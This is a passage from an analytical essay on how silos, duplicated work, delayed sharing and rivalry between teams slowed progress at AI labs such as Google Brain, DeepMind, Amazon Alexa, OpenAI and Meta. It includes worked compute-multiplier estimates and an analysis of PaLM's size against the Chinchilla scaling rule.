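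In this example, the groups lose more by not combining their results than by finding the same improvements twice. If each improvement is worth 2% more compute, all twelve together give a compute multiplier of about 1.27, and the 8.2 that the isolated groups find give about 1.18. But the groups only reach 1.18 if an integrator collects everyone's results. If each group trains its own model with only its own three improvements, its multiplier is 1.06.

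### Two libraries on one base

Brain and DeepMind both used JAX, a library from Google researchers for fast numerical computing on AI chips. JAX leaves much of a neural network's bookkeeping, such as tracking its parameters, to other libraries. DeepMind wrote one called Haiku and Brain wrote one called Flax, and the code for both is public.

DeepMind released its Haiku library publicly in February 2020 after several months of testing, as Yuan (2020) reported in *DeepMind Releases New JAX Libraries for Neural Networks and Reinforcement Learning*. Brain released an early version of *Flax* the same year, in close collaboration with the JAX team, according to the Flax project page. The two libraries do much the same job. The Flax guide for people switching from Haiku shows the same small networks written in both, and the code that defines the layers is very similar. The code that stores the parameters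 and runs the training differs more, although the guide covers a 2024 version of Flax and the two libraries may have been closer at the start.

In July 2023, three months after Google announced the merger, the combined lab recommended Flax over Haiku for new projects. According to the notice on Google DeepMind's *Haiku* page, this was because Flax had all of Haiku's features and more, a larger development team and more users outside Alphabet. The lab stopped adding features to Haiku but planned to support it indefinitely because its own researchers still used it heavily. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) was still releasing updates to keep Haiku working with the latest JAX.

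The two labs seem to have duplicated effort by building the same tool separately, and the merged lab chose one. Neither library was secret, though, and Analytics India Magazine already listed Flax among the alternatives when it covered Haiku's release. DeepMind's engineers had begun work on Haiku months earlier, and nobody has published what they knew about Flax at that point.

DeepMind also had a reason to want its own library. Nearly everyone there used Sonnet, an in-house library for an older system called TensorFlow, and some of Sonnet's developers wrote Haiku to match it closely so that colleagues could easily move their code to JAX. DeepMind might well have built Haiku even if its developers had been able to read Flax's code.

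Flax spread beyond Brain despite the division between the labs, and its developers counted hundreds of users in various Alphabet research departments. The separation probably mattered most because it let both Flax and DeepMind's Haiku grow for three years, with each lab suiting its own users and neither having to give way. Haiku's citation lists only five authors, so the salaries were a small expense for Google. The duplication was probably a bigger problem for researchers who wanted to reuse a model from the other lab and had to translate it first.

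### Alexa and OpenAI

Amazon is a clearer case of duplicated effort. Mihail Eric joined the research side of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, in early 2019 and left in July 2021, according to Fortune (2024). His team was supposed to bring the latest AI research into the product, and it built the Alexa organisation's first large language models. Eric (2024) recalls in *How Alexa Dropped the Ball on Being the Top Conversational System* that Amazon had deliberately divided Alexa into many small teams, and that some teams in different places worked on the same problems.

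Eric was leading work on training large transformers when his team learned that an internal cloud team had independently started similar work. The two teams met to work out how to build the training system together. After several weeks of half-kept promises, each built its own. Eric calls the result "duplicated efforts" and thinks it made the models worse, because the teams shared no data, infrastructure or lessons.

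The teams repeated work even though they knew of each other, and neither could use what the other had made. Eric's team had gone to the meetings because it wanted a common system, and by Eric's account it would have skipped at least part of its work if it could have gotten the other team's. This fits the definition of duplicated effort, and the barrier that caused it was a silo. Eric blames managers who were protecting their territory.

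Eric's account gives one side of a failed collaboration, and he wrote it three years after he left, when OpenAI's latest release had made Alexa look out of date. Amazon had other problems that would have hurt even a united team. Researchers waited weeks for access to internal data because of customer privacy rules, and they had to run experiments on ordinary processors, which are badly suited to training transformers. No one can check Eric's belief that the joint project could have become Amazon's ChatGPT.

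Silos can't be the whole explanation for duplicated effort if it also occurs in a company where teams cooperate readily, as Calvin French-Owen describes in *Reflections on OpenAI* (July 2025). In his account, unrelated teams at OpenAI often arrived at the same idea. Besides the half-dozen libraries for the same job, he remembers three or four prototypes of Codex, the coding product, before the company decided to launch one. He started on an internal project that resembled another, ChatGPT Connectors.

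French-Owen attributes the duplication to people's freedom to start work without asking permission. A few people would start something, and others would join if it showed promise. He doesn't blame the duplication on OpenAI's secrecy, which he ties to outside scrutiny.

The Codex prototypes fit Nelson's argument well, though nobody seems to have planned them as a parallel search. They were cheap to build, nobody knew what a good coding agent should look like, and OpenAI chose a direction before the expensive stage. It then merged two teams, which built the product in seven weeks. The duplicate libraries are harder to justify. Managing a queue of jobs is a familiar engineering problem, and all six libraries for it need maintenance until someone removes five. OpenAI could have avoided the extra maintenance with a rule about shared tools, but more openness would have helped little because the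 code was already in a shared repository.

The same freedom that leads to duplicated work also leaves gaps. French-Owen writes that researchers at OpenAI tended to choose problems that intrigued them, and that probably nobody would work on something they considered boring or solved. A lab can therefore have several teams working on one exciting idea while a duller but more important one is neglected.

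### Compute quotas inside Brain

Jeff Dean's memo was about splitting a budget, which is a separate problem from repeating work. Google Brain also split its chips internally.

David Luan ran engineering at OpenAI, then led Google's work on large language models for about a year. He described the arrangement in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* (2024). Brain gave everyone credits to buy time on chips at a price set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to work. Luan is the former colleague whose criticism Dean partly accepted in his 2026 interview with Latent Space. Dean recognised the system at once as "the brain marketplace for compute quotas".

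A market like this suits a lab of small projects, since many people can try things without a manager's approval, but it works badly for large models. If twenty researchers hold equal credits, each can train a model with only 5% of the compute, and would need a compute multiplier of 20 to match a run that used all of it. Dario Amodei calls multipliers of 1.2 common, and it would take 16 or 17 separate improvements of that size to reach 20.

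Small compute quotas can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusions. Wen and colleagues found that an optimizer's advantage shrank in larger models, which a team that could run only their smallest tests could not have seen.

All of this can happen without barriers to sharing information, and Luan doesn't describe Brain's researchers as hiding anything from each other. He thinks Google should have given half of its AI chips to Noam Shazeer, who was already talking about a model with a trillion parameters in 2017. Luan had an interest in the comparison because he had been on the winning side.

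Luan's story also shows the danger of worrying too much about duplication. While OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, he woke up every day afraid that, given Shazeer's work at Google, "we're probably just doing duplicative research." OpenAI continued and succeeded first because Google never committed enough chips to the idea. If OpenAI had stopped to avoid repeating Google's work, it would have given up one of its most important models because of a competitor's project that had stalled.

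OpenAI's leaders now decide how to allocate its chips. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen said that every month or two he and a colleague try to understand each of about 300 projects and rank them. By June 2026, he told Latent Space, OpenAI was giving large blocks of compute to perhaps three to five bets in each research division, while managers had smaller pools to use as they liked. The large blocks prevent the problem Brain had, and the smaller pools leave room for parallel attempts that need little compute.

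Two people who have read about all 300 projects are well placed to notice duplicates, though Chen did not present the review as a search for them. They may not be able to do much about the duplicates they notice, because the research organisation has about 500 people, fewer than two per project, and Chen admitted that people make backroom deals for chips.

### How much repetition openness would remove

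The best measurement of how much secrecy increases duplication comes from patents. Before late 2000, the US patent office generally kept an application secret until it granted the patent. A new law then made publication 18 months after filing the default. In *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (2020), Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues used the change as a natural experiment, counting how often examiners objected to later applications because an earlier patent already covered the idea or made it obvious.

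Earlier publication cut these duplicated claims by 2.9% to 14.3%, depending on the method. One comparison of patents filed within a month before or after the law took effect found a drop of about 10% to 13% in American data and 5% to 10% in European data. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that inventors were doing more than rewording their claims to get past the examiner.

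This is good evidence that secrecy causes duplication, but most of the duplication remained after the change. Inventors still missed published applications, or had started before they could read them. The study compares separate inventors and firms, and it counts patent claims, not experiments. Sharing inside an AI lab could reduce duplication more, because colleagues can pass on working code and failed tests the same day, while a patent application is published after a year and a half and is written in legal language. It could also reduce duplication less, if most repetition comes from the kind of freedom French-Owen describes.

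Silos should therefore be blamed only for repetition that would not have happened if everyone in the same lab could see everything, leaving out any repeats that someone used as a check or a hedge. Of the cases here, Amazon's two training systems most clearly meet that test. Haiku and Flax meet it only in part, for the years in which no one made the labs settle on a single library. OpenAI's spare queue libraries and Brain's scattered chips do not meet it, because a company with no internal barriers would still have to deal with both.

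## Slower spread of ideas

When two groups unknowingly do the same work, each at least gets the result. A lab can lose more when one group finds something useful and the others keep training models without it. This loss never appears in a budget because the other groups don't know what they missed.

### How an idea passes between groups

Before a group can use an idea from elsewhere, someone in it has to learn that the idea exists, get enough detail to apply it, and find that it works in their own setting. A researcher may hear over lunch that another team has a better way of filtering web pages but never get the code. Another researcher may have the code but find that the method doesn't improve a larger model.

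Morten Hansen, a management scholar, distinguished between searching for knowledge and transferring it. His 1999 study of 120 product-development projects in 41 divisions of a large electronics company examined the ties between project teams and other divisions. A tie is weak if people seldom talk and strong if they work together closely. AcaWiki's *The search-transfer problem* summarises his argument that weak ties are good for search but perhaps less good for transfer. Weak ties sped up projects that needed simple knowledge but slowed down those that needed complex knowledge, because transferring complex knowledge usually takes a strong tie.

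AI labs have both kinds of knowledge. The right amount of training text for a model of a given size is simple knowledge that fits in a sentence. A filter for web pages involves hundreds of small choices, some of which its makers have forgotten, so a team that wants to copy it will probably have to meet with them. Researchers can learn the right amount of text from a monthly talk, but all they can learn about the filter is whom to ask.

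In *Knowledge networks*, Hansen (2002) later tried to explain why some business units benefit from knowledge elsewhere in the company while others don't. He argued that one has to consider both how closely related the units' knowledge is and what relations connect them. By that reasoning, a silo does the most harm between groups that have similar problems and little contact, such as the language-model teams at Google Brain and DeepMind.

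Different silos block different steps in the spread of an idea. When two labs share papers but no code, people learn of an idea late and lack the detail to use it. A need-to-know compartment can stop outsiders from learning that the idea exists, so they can't ask for it, and the people inside may not know who else could use it. When a codebase is open but nobody reads it, people could find every detail there but have no reason to look.

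Separation also makes tests of borrowed ideas less reliable. If an idea doesn't help, either it doesn't suit the new setting or the team implemented it wrongly. The inventor could often tell which, but a team that cannot ask may drop a good idea because of its own mistake.

Some ideas need knowledge that no single group has. Noam Shazeer gave an example in Patel's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, the early 2025 interview. Chips can do many more calculations per second if each calculation is less precise. People who design training methods dislike low precision because it is risky and irritating to work with, so if chip designers ask them what to build, they will say they want high precision. Somebody has to understand both sides to see that lower precision is worth the trouble. Dean said it might make the model run three times faster. A silo between the two groups would prevent this idea rather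 than just delay it, because neither group would have a reason to propose it.

The merged Google lab gave people both strong and weak ties. Dean described a kitchen area with about 50 desks, where someone with a new idea soon meets a colleague who has already tried it. For weaker ties, he had about 120 chat rooms on Gemini topics, where he could wake up in California to find results from London. Nobody can read that many closely, but a person who skims them will know whom to ask.

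### What pooling twelve improvements is worth

Suppose four groups each find three improvements in a year, all twelve are different, and each has a compute multiplier of 1.15. If the improvements combine fully, a training run that uses all twelve has a multiplier of 1.15¹², or about 5.35. A sealed group with only its own three has a multiplier of 1.15³, or about 1.52, so it would need about 3.5 times as many chips to match the pooled run.

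The gap is so large because the improvements compound. Nine missing improvements of 15% each multiply to a factor of 3.5, while adding them would give a factor of only 2.35.

Few silos are completely sealed, so it is more realistic to ask how much a delay in sharing slows progress. In the table below, each group finds its three improvements at a steady rate over the year. It can use its own immediately but has to wait for everyone else's.

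| Wait for other groups' results | Improvements available after a year | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5.35 |
| 1 month | 11.25 | 4.82 |
| 3 months | 9.75 | 3.91 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 2.85 |
| Never shared | 3 | 1.52 |

If the groups continue this way for years, a group with a six-month wait stays 4.5 improvements behind. Every idea eventually reaches it, but it still has a lasting disadvantage of about 1.9 times in compute.

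Delays don't always cause the gradual loss shown in the table, because a lab that trains one large model a year has to fix most of the recipe before the run starts. An idea that arrives two weeks before the start instead of three months before may be just as useful, but if it arrives two weeks after, the lab may have to train the whole model without it. The average delay therefore matters less than which ideas miss the start of a run.

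Real improvements combine less neatly than these. Two of them may remove the same waste. If one team deletes repeated web pages and another deletes low-quality pages, they will often delete the same pages, and the second deletion will add little. Improvements can also interfere with each other, and Shazeer estimates that changes fail to stack half the time. If only six of the twelve stack, the pooled multiplier falls from 5.35 to 2.31. The sealed group would keep one or two of its three, for a multiplier of 1.15 or 1.32. The advantage of pooling is then about a factor of two instead of 3.5.

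The work of combining improvements also grows faster than their number. Three improvements make three pairs that might interact badly, while twelve make 66. The number of possible recipes rises from 8 to 4,096, more than any lab can test. Shazeer added that an integrator may reject a change that works, because every change complicates the code, which slows people down and adds risk. Some gains also shrink as the model grows, as Wen and colleagues found with optimizers.

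All of this lowers the value of pooling, but some of it strengthens the case for contact between groups. A group that trains its own model with three improvements doesn't find out that one of them conflicts with another group's work. If the lab later merges the two, people have to resolve the conflict long after both teams have built on their own versions.

### PaLM and Chinchilla

In the spring of 2022, Google's two labs published results that allow a rough calculation of what one late idea can cost.

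DeepMind's result was about how to divide training compute between model size and text. The compute needed to train a language model is roughly six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it is trained on. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must therefore be trained on less text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. They estimated that a lab with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

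*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports a different answer, based on more than 400 models trained at DeepMind with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. It concludes that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, both should be about 3.2 times larger. In practice, this comes to about 20 tokens per parameter.

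They tested the rule against DeepMind's largest model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on nearly every other test. The two models also differed in their optimizer and a few smaller details, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a wide lead.

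The Chinchilla paper is dated 29 March 2022. Six days later, Google Research announced PaLM in the post *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022). PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per parameter. By DeepMind's rule, it was much too large for that amount of text.

The extra cost follows from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their experiments. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its number of parameters N and of training tokens D:

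L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The next term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by limited text. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated.

The original fit of those constants contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) repeated the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, PaLM's limited size adds 0.040 to its loss and its limited text adds 0.093, so PaLM would have gained by giving up some parameters for more text.

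The cheapest model with the same total penalty of 0.133 splits it almost evenly, 0.068 for size and 0.065 for text. It has about 116 billion parameters and reads about 2.1 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 1.46 × 10²⁴ elementary calculations, compared with 2.53 × 10²⁴ for PaLM. The same steps with the original constants give a larger saving:

| Constants | PaLM's predicted loss | Parameters in the cheapest equal model | Tokens | PaLM's compute divided by this model's |
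|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded as printed | 1.924 | 35 billion | 3.3 trillion | 3.6 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.904 | 49 billion | 3.0 trillion | 2.9 |
| Corrected | 1.950 | 116 billion | 2.1 trillion | 1.7 |

The corrected figure is the best of the three, because the original constants are inconsistent with the rest of DeepMind's work. They imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's two other methods, Chinchilla itself and the corrected constants all point to about 20. By the corrected figure, PaLM used about 1.7 times as much compute as its predicted loss required. Missing three improvements of 1.2 times each, a size that Dario Amodei calls common, would have about the same effect on a run.

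The calculation assumes that a formula fitted to models of up to 16 billion parameters holds at 540 billion. It also assumes that PaLM's text and design would behave like DeepMind's, and that Google could have found another 1.3 trillion tokens of equally good text. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that their rule might recommend slightly oversized models at the largest compute budgets, in which case 1.7 would be an underestimate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how much the general rule depended on details of the original analysis and confirmed the rule.

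A factor of 1.7 in compute also makes only a small difference to the finished model. Eight days after the PaLM announcement, four of the Chinchilla researchers wrote in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* that the best use of PaLM's budget would have been 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, that model would have had a loss of 1.938, compared with 1.950 for PaLM. Despite its less efficient balance of parameters and tokens, PaLM did better than Chinchilla on a range of tasks because it was trained with more than four times the compute.

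The bigger saving might have come after training. A model uses its parameters for every token it produces, so one with 140 billion would have cost roughly a quarter as much to run as PaLM. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use has reason to train an even smaller model on even more text.

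### Whether the separation was to blame

Within days, a commenter on the forum post *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* took PaLM as a sign of how badly the two labs communicated, and suggested that DeepMind might have let Brain waste millions of dollars of computing time. The commenter quoted an unnamed Google employee as saying, "we find out about this stuff the same way you do—from Twitter". The quote is hearsay, and the employee may not have worked on PaLM or known who had talked to whom.

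The separation can only be to blame if DeepMind had the result before Brain settled PaLM's size. Google didn't give a start date for training in its announcement, but it thanked Shazeer as a member of the PaLM team. He left Google in 2021, so at least some of the work that went into PaLM dates from that year or earlier. But Google may have been thanking him for code or design ideas that long preceded the training run.

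DeepMind must have known its result months before it published, because its researchers first used the small experiments to choose Chinchilla's size, then trained Chinchilla on as much compute as Gopher had used, tested it and wrote the paper. A message to Brain during those months might have helped, unless PaLM was already training, since engineers cannot change a model's size during a run without largely starting again.

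The labs had personal connections. Dean's former collaborator Oriol Vinyals co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, and the PaLM announcement acknowledges Dean as an adviser to the project. Chinchilla's main lesson, to train a smaller model on more text, was simple enough for even casual acquaintances to pass on in conversation. It is unknown whether anyone did.

The announcement also compares PaLM with Chinchilla on 58 tasks, so Brain's researchers had DeepMind's scores on those tasks by 4 April. They may have got them from the paper published six days earlier or directly from colleagues. Either way, they used the scores to judge a finished model, so having them doesn't show that the researchers had heard the advice in time to follow it.

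Even if DeepMind had told PaLM's designers in time, they would still have had reasons to hesitate. The advice contradicted the rule that OpenAI had published and most of the field had followed. Before Chinchilla finished training, the evidence came from models at most a thirtieth of PaLM's size. A careful team might have waited for Chinchilla's results, and by then it might have lost its place in the queue for chips.

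Training text was another constraint. The smaller model needed 2.1 trillion tokens, 2.7 times as many as PaLM was trained on, and Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that their rule required far more data than was then used to train large models. Google had plenty of web pages, but someone would have had to collect, filter and check another 1.3 trillion tokens.

Brain may also have wanted a very large model for its own sake. PaLM was the first large-scale use of Pathways, Google's new system for training one model across thousands of chips, and Narang and Chowdhery describe its 6,144 chips as the largest such configuration to date. They also emphasise that new abilities appear as models grow. A 116-billion-parameter model would have been a less impressive demonstration, even if it had reached the same loss.

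DeepMind had made the same mistake, which is the most important evidence against blaming the separation. By the corrected formula, Gopher used about twice as much compute as it needed to reach its predicted loss, a slightly worse ratio than PaLM's. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens. All of these teams had seen OpenAI's advice, which had spread quickly because it was public, but the correction had not yet spread.

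The separation therefore wasted between 0% and about 42% of PaLM's compute, where the upper figure is the saving implied by the corrected formula. It wasted nothing if Brain fixed PaLM's size before DeepMind had a convincing result. The waste was close to 42% only if DeepMind knew early enough, nobody told Brain, and Brain would have acted on the news and found the additional training text. Google could narrow the range by checking its records for when Brain froze PaLM's design and when DeepMind's small experiments first pointed to a smaller model.

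### Remote work, moving laboratories and secret patents

Studies of other organisations provide better evidence of cause and effect. Each of the three below uses an event that changed people's contact with each other, or their access to information, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas.

*The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang, Holtz and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the emails, calendars, instant messages, calls and working hours of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States over the first six months of 2020. Some of them already worked from home before the pandemic, when nearly everyone else started to. The pandemic disrupted these remote workers' lives too, but it didn't change where they worked, so the study could compare them with the others to separate the effect of company-wide remote work from the pandemic's other effects.

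Yang and colleagues report that remote work made the network of who worked with whom more static and siloed, with fewer bridges between distant parts of the company. People also spent less time talking live and relied more on messages they could answer later. The researchers think both changes may make it harder to get and share new information.

Brain and DeepMind were in a fairly similar position. Staff in California and London shared few working hours and must have relied heavily on messages. But the study measured contact and did not track whether ideas spread between groups. Microsoft's staff had also met in person before 2020, and many could draw on those relationships for months, while Brain and DeepMind had grown up on different continents and had fewer such relationships.

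Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied what happens when laboratories become neighbours. Ordinary comparisons of neighbouring labs are unreliable because scientists who want to work together often arrange to be close. On the Jussieu campus in Paris, the university spent 17 years removing asbestos from its buildings. The work forced laboratories to move and limited where they could go, so the scientists could not freely choose their new neighbours.

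The results suggest that the effort of finding a partner is a major obstacle to scientific collaboration. According to Catalini, that effort influenced which scientists worked together, while the effort of carrying out a project influenced how good the work was. Hansen makes a similar distinction between search and transfer. Clancy, who discusses the study in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, concludes that being near each other matters a great deal for starting a working relationship and much less once it exists.

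If that holds in AI labs, a company could separate two teams that already know each other and lose fairly little, at least for a while. It would lose more by separating people who have never met, and a lab that hires quickly has many such people. Companies do act on this logic. Catalini mentions that Microsoft relocated 1,200 engineers to encourage chance conversations, which cut their travel time between buildings by 46%. University laboratories, however, are free to tell their neighbours what they are doing. Putting a compartment next door to another team will not help much, because its members cannot discuss their work.

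The third case involves deliberate secrecy. From 1940 to 1945 the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, for inventions ranging from radar and cryptography to synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. The economist Daniel Gross, in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the policy's abrupt end to study the effects of secrecy.

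He found that secrecy had impeded later inventions that built on the hidden ones and had restricted commercial use. Companies that had received the orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the change lasted until at least 1960. But the policy seems to have worked, since sensitive technology largely stayed out of public view.

Secret patent applications from 1945 were cited by later patents 15% more often than those from 1940, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019). The 1945 applications were hidden for much less time, which suggests that long secrecy reduced an invention's influence even after the secrecy ended. But inventions from 1945 may also have been more useful after the war for other reasons, and a 15% difference is not enormous for up to five years of secrecy.

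The finding about later inventions is the most relevant to AI labs, because it concerns people who could not build on ideas they could not see. The loss could be larger in AI, where methods go out of date in months. A technique released after five years may be worthless, whereas a radar design or a new plastic can be useful for decades. The companies' retreat from secret fields is harder to apply to AI labs. Secrecy orders withheld the inventor's patent, which took away the expected reward as well as the audience. An AI researcher in a compartment still gets a salary, and the company still uses the invention.

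Patent citations also miss ideas shared through official channels. The government could pass a secret radar design to another military contractor without leaving a citation. An AI lab can likewise share secret work by adding a person to a compartment's access list, so the patent figures may overstate the harm in a lab that grants access readily.

### Papers as a route between groups

For years, researchers at Google Brain and DeepMind could learn from each other's published papers without any cooperation between their managers. DeepMind got the transformer from a public paper, and Brain could get the Chinchilla rule, that training text should grow at about the same rate as model size, in the same way. By 2023 Google's researchers had checked the rule themselves, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite the report on PaLM 2, PaLM's successor, among the studies that replicated it.

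That sequence covers every step an idea has to go through, and it took roughly a year. The longest step may have been testing the rule, which each lab needs to do on its own data even after a paper is published. A 2024 study, which Besiroglu and colleagues also cite, found that the best ratio of text to parameters is lower when the text is better.

Published papers are good for search, because they reach people the author would never have thought to tell. They are much worse for transfer, as the error in the Chinchilla fit illustrates. The paper rounded one constant from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raised the predicted penalty for limited text by about 13% for a typical dataset. The software that fitted the formula had also stopped too early, which made the constants wrong and their stated precision implausibly high. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about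 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

To find this out, they had to reconstruct DeepMind's data by extracting 240 points from a chart in the paper and working out each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They found the unrounded constants in comments in the paper's source file. Their work appeared two years after the original paper, and one of the original's lead authors then explained what had gone wrong with the software. A colleague with the original spreadsheet could have repeated the fit in an afternoon.

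Shazeer told Patel in the early 2025 interview that Google now publishes less, and Dean described three approaches. Google might not publish something it considers critical. It might put another technique into a product first, then decide whether to write a full paper, a less detailed account, or nothing. It publishes other work openly, including many papers at the main conferences. Dean's model for the second approach was the cameras in Google's phones, where his colleagues often released a feature, such as taking pictures in low light, before they published the research behind it.

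A delay meant for competitors also affects colleagues who rely on the paper. If two groups in a company learn of each other's work only through publications, holding papers back for six months makes each group learn of the other's results six months later, even if no internal rule changes. In the example of the twelve improvements, going from no wait to a six-month wait would cut the multiplier from 5.35 to 2.85. If the company stops publishing altogether, each group has only its own three improvements and whatever it can read from elsewhere.

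The same policy does much less damage in a lab with good internal channels. Dean could read London's results in a chat room the next morning, so the Gemini team did not need a paper to learn of them. Groups in the company without access to those chat rooms may still depend on papers.

In February 2023, while Brain and DeepMind were still separate, Dean told Google's AI staff to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products, the Washington Post reported that May. The new rule had little time to deepen the division, because people from both labs were already working on Gemini in March and Google announced the merger in April. If the labs had stayed apart, the rule would have limited one of the main ways ideas passed between them.

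When every lab publishes less, each also has fewer outside ideas to use. METR found that most of the gain in the NanoGPT speedrun came from existing papers and software. If the same is true of large models, each lab will have to find more of its improvements itself as publishing declines, and will depend more on its own groups sharing what they find.

Companies also sometimes learned from what others did with the research they published. When Patel asked whether Google regretted releasing the transformer, Shazeer replied that Google had probably needed to see how big the opportunity was, which often shows in what other companies do. Google had the idea in 2017 but learned much of its value by watching competitors use it. A company that keeps a method secret has to judge its value alone, and the people working on it may be too few, or too busy with other work, to try its most important use.

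Secrecy also removes outside critics. OpenAI's 2020 advice misled several labs. A competitor corrected it, and outsiders then corrected part of the correction. If the work had been compartmentalized, only people with access could have caught either mistake, and they might have planned several expensive training runs around it first.

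## Rivalry between groups

Ideas also fail to spread when the people who have them gain by keeping them to themselves. Two groups in a company are rivals when each is better off if the other fails. A team that works through weekends to build the company's best model is ambitious, but it becomes another team's rival when it benefits from that team's failed experiment, because the failure frees some chips or leaves one fewer candidate for a promotion.

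Rivalry requires two groups that want the same thing and can't both have it, as when Google Brain and DeepMind each wanted to train a competitor to GPT-4. Most groups in an AI lab are not rivals. For example, the people who write software for the chips gain nothing if the people who collect data do badly.

### Why a group might keep a result to itself

Suppose two groups are each training a model, and the company will release only the better one, choosing at random if they are equally good. The winners get most of next year's chips, their names on the model and the senior jobs. Each group has found one improvement with a compute multiplier of 1.2, which it can share or keep to itself.

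| Group A | Group B | A's multiplier | B's multiplier | Chance that A wins | Released model's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Shares | 1.44 | 1.44 | 50% | 1.44 |
| Keeps | Shares | 1.44 | 1.20 | 100% | 1.44 |
| Shares | Keeps | 1.20 | 1.44 | 0% | 1.44 |
| Keeps | Keeps | 1.20 | 1.20 | 50% | 1.20 |

A raises its chance of winning by 50 percentage points if it withholds its result, whether or not B shares, and the same is true for B. If both therefore withhold their results, each has a 50% chance, the same as if both had shared, but the company would need 20% more chips to make up for the missing improvement. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

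The dilemma depends on how the company rewards its groups. If it trains one model from both groups' work and credits everyone whose improvement goes in, a group gains nothing by withholding a result. Groups that will need each other's help next year also have a reason to share. A's members may also care about the company's model for its own sake. If B withholds its result, A can raise the released model's multiplier from 1.20 to 1.44 by sharing, but it gives up its even chance of winning. Sharing is then worthwhile for A only if its members value that increase more than half as much as they value winning.

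The wider argument that rivalry and silos reinforce each other goes like this:

1. A lab has less compute, less room in the final model and fewer senior posts than its groups want.
2. Managers hand these out by comparing the groups' results.
3. A group that shares a good result therefore helps its competitors as well as the company.
4. If winning matters more to the group than the company's model does, it shares late or not at all, and becomes a silo.
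5. Groups that can't see each other's work trust each other less and plan competing versions of the same thing, so they fight harder over the next round of chips.

The shortage of compute is well documented, but it is much less certain that groups with something to gain from secrecy will keep their work secret. They may complain to a manager or leave instead. Researchers also earn credit by sharing their findings, and another team will have trouble claiming an idea if everyone in the building knows whose it was.

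The argument is also circular, so it doesn't establish which comes first. A shortage of chips could set groups against each other before any barrier exists between them, or management could build a barrier for some other reason and set them against each other that way. A failed model could also lead to both, because managers reorganise after a failure and the groups blame each other for it. Meta's history has some evidence for each possibility.

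### Two language models in one research lab

Meta has had a research lab called Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) for more than a decade. In 2022 a mostly American team at FAIR released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Another FAIR team, in Paris, was developing a smaller model called Llama, which the team believed could be efficient enough to rival larger ones.

The Information reported in September 2023 that the two teams had fought over computing power. Many of Llama's makers had quit, embittered by the fight, according to the article's opening, which is reproduced in Slashdot's *Inside Meta's AI Drama* (2023). McKay's longer summary, *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*, reports that the Paris team thought it was getting too little compute compared with the OPT team, and that the tension remained after the dispute went up the chain of command.

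In February 2023, a week before Llama's release, the head of FAIR's Paris office, Antoine Bordes, resigned, burnt out from working California hours. His departure deepened the division between the OPT and Llama teams, and people left both. Meta eventually dropped OPT and assigned members of both teams to Llama 2. Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR, told The Information that leaders from different parts of the business divided the compute roughly once a month. She acknowledged "some tension" between the Llama team and others.

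The two teams belonged to one lab with one head, so they became rivals without any formal barrier between them. Chips were scarce and both teams were making the same kind of product, which was enough to cause the rivalry, though being separated by an ocean and several time zones probably made it worse. The episode is good evidence that scarcity causes rivalry, but it doesn't show that rivalry leads to secrecy, because neither summary of the article includes an accusation that a team hid its results.

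It is hard to tell how many people left because of the fight. The Information's sources said that more than half of the Llama paper's 14 authors had left. A Slashdot reader who looked them up on LinkedIn found that only four had left. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by The Decoder, counted six who had left or announced they were leaving, along with eight of the OPT paper's 19 authors.

By the Journal's count, the Llama team, whose model survived, lost 43% of its authors, and the OPT team, whose model Meta abandoned, lost 42%. If losing the contest had driven people out, the OPT team should have lost more. The fight may have worn out both teams equally, but there are simpler explanations. Meta had laid off some of these authors, according to *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?*, another summary of the Journal's reporting. McKay points out that everyone who wrote Google's transformer paper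 had left Google, too. Llama's authors also kept leaving long after OPT was gone. In May 2025 Business Insider found only three of the 14 still at Meta, and many of the others had joined or founded competitors, most visibly Mistral in Paris.

### From closer ties to Llama 4

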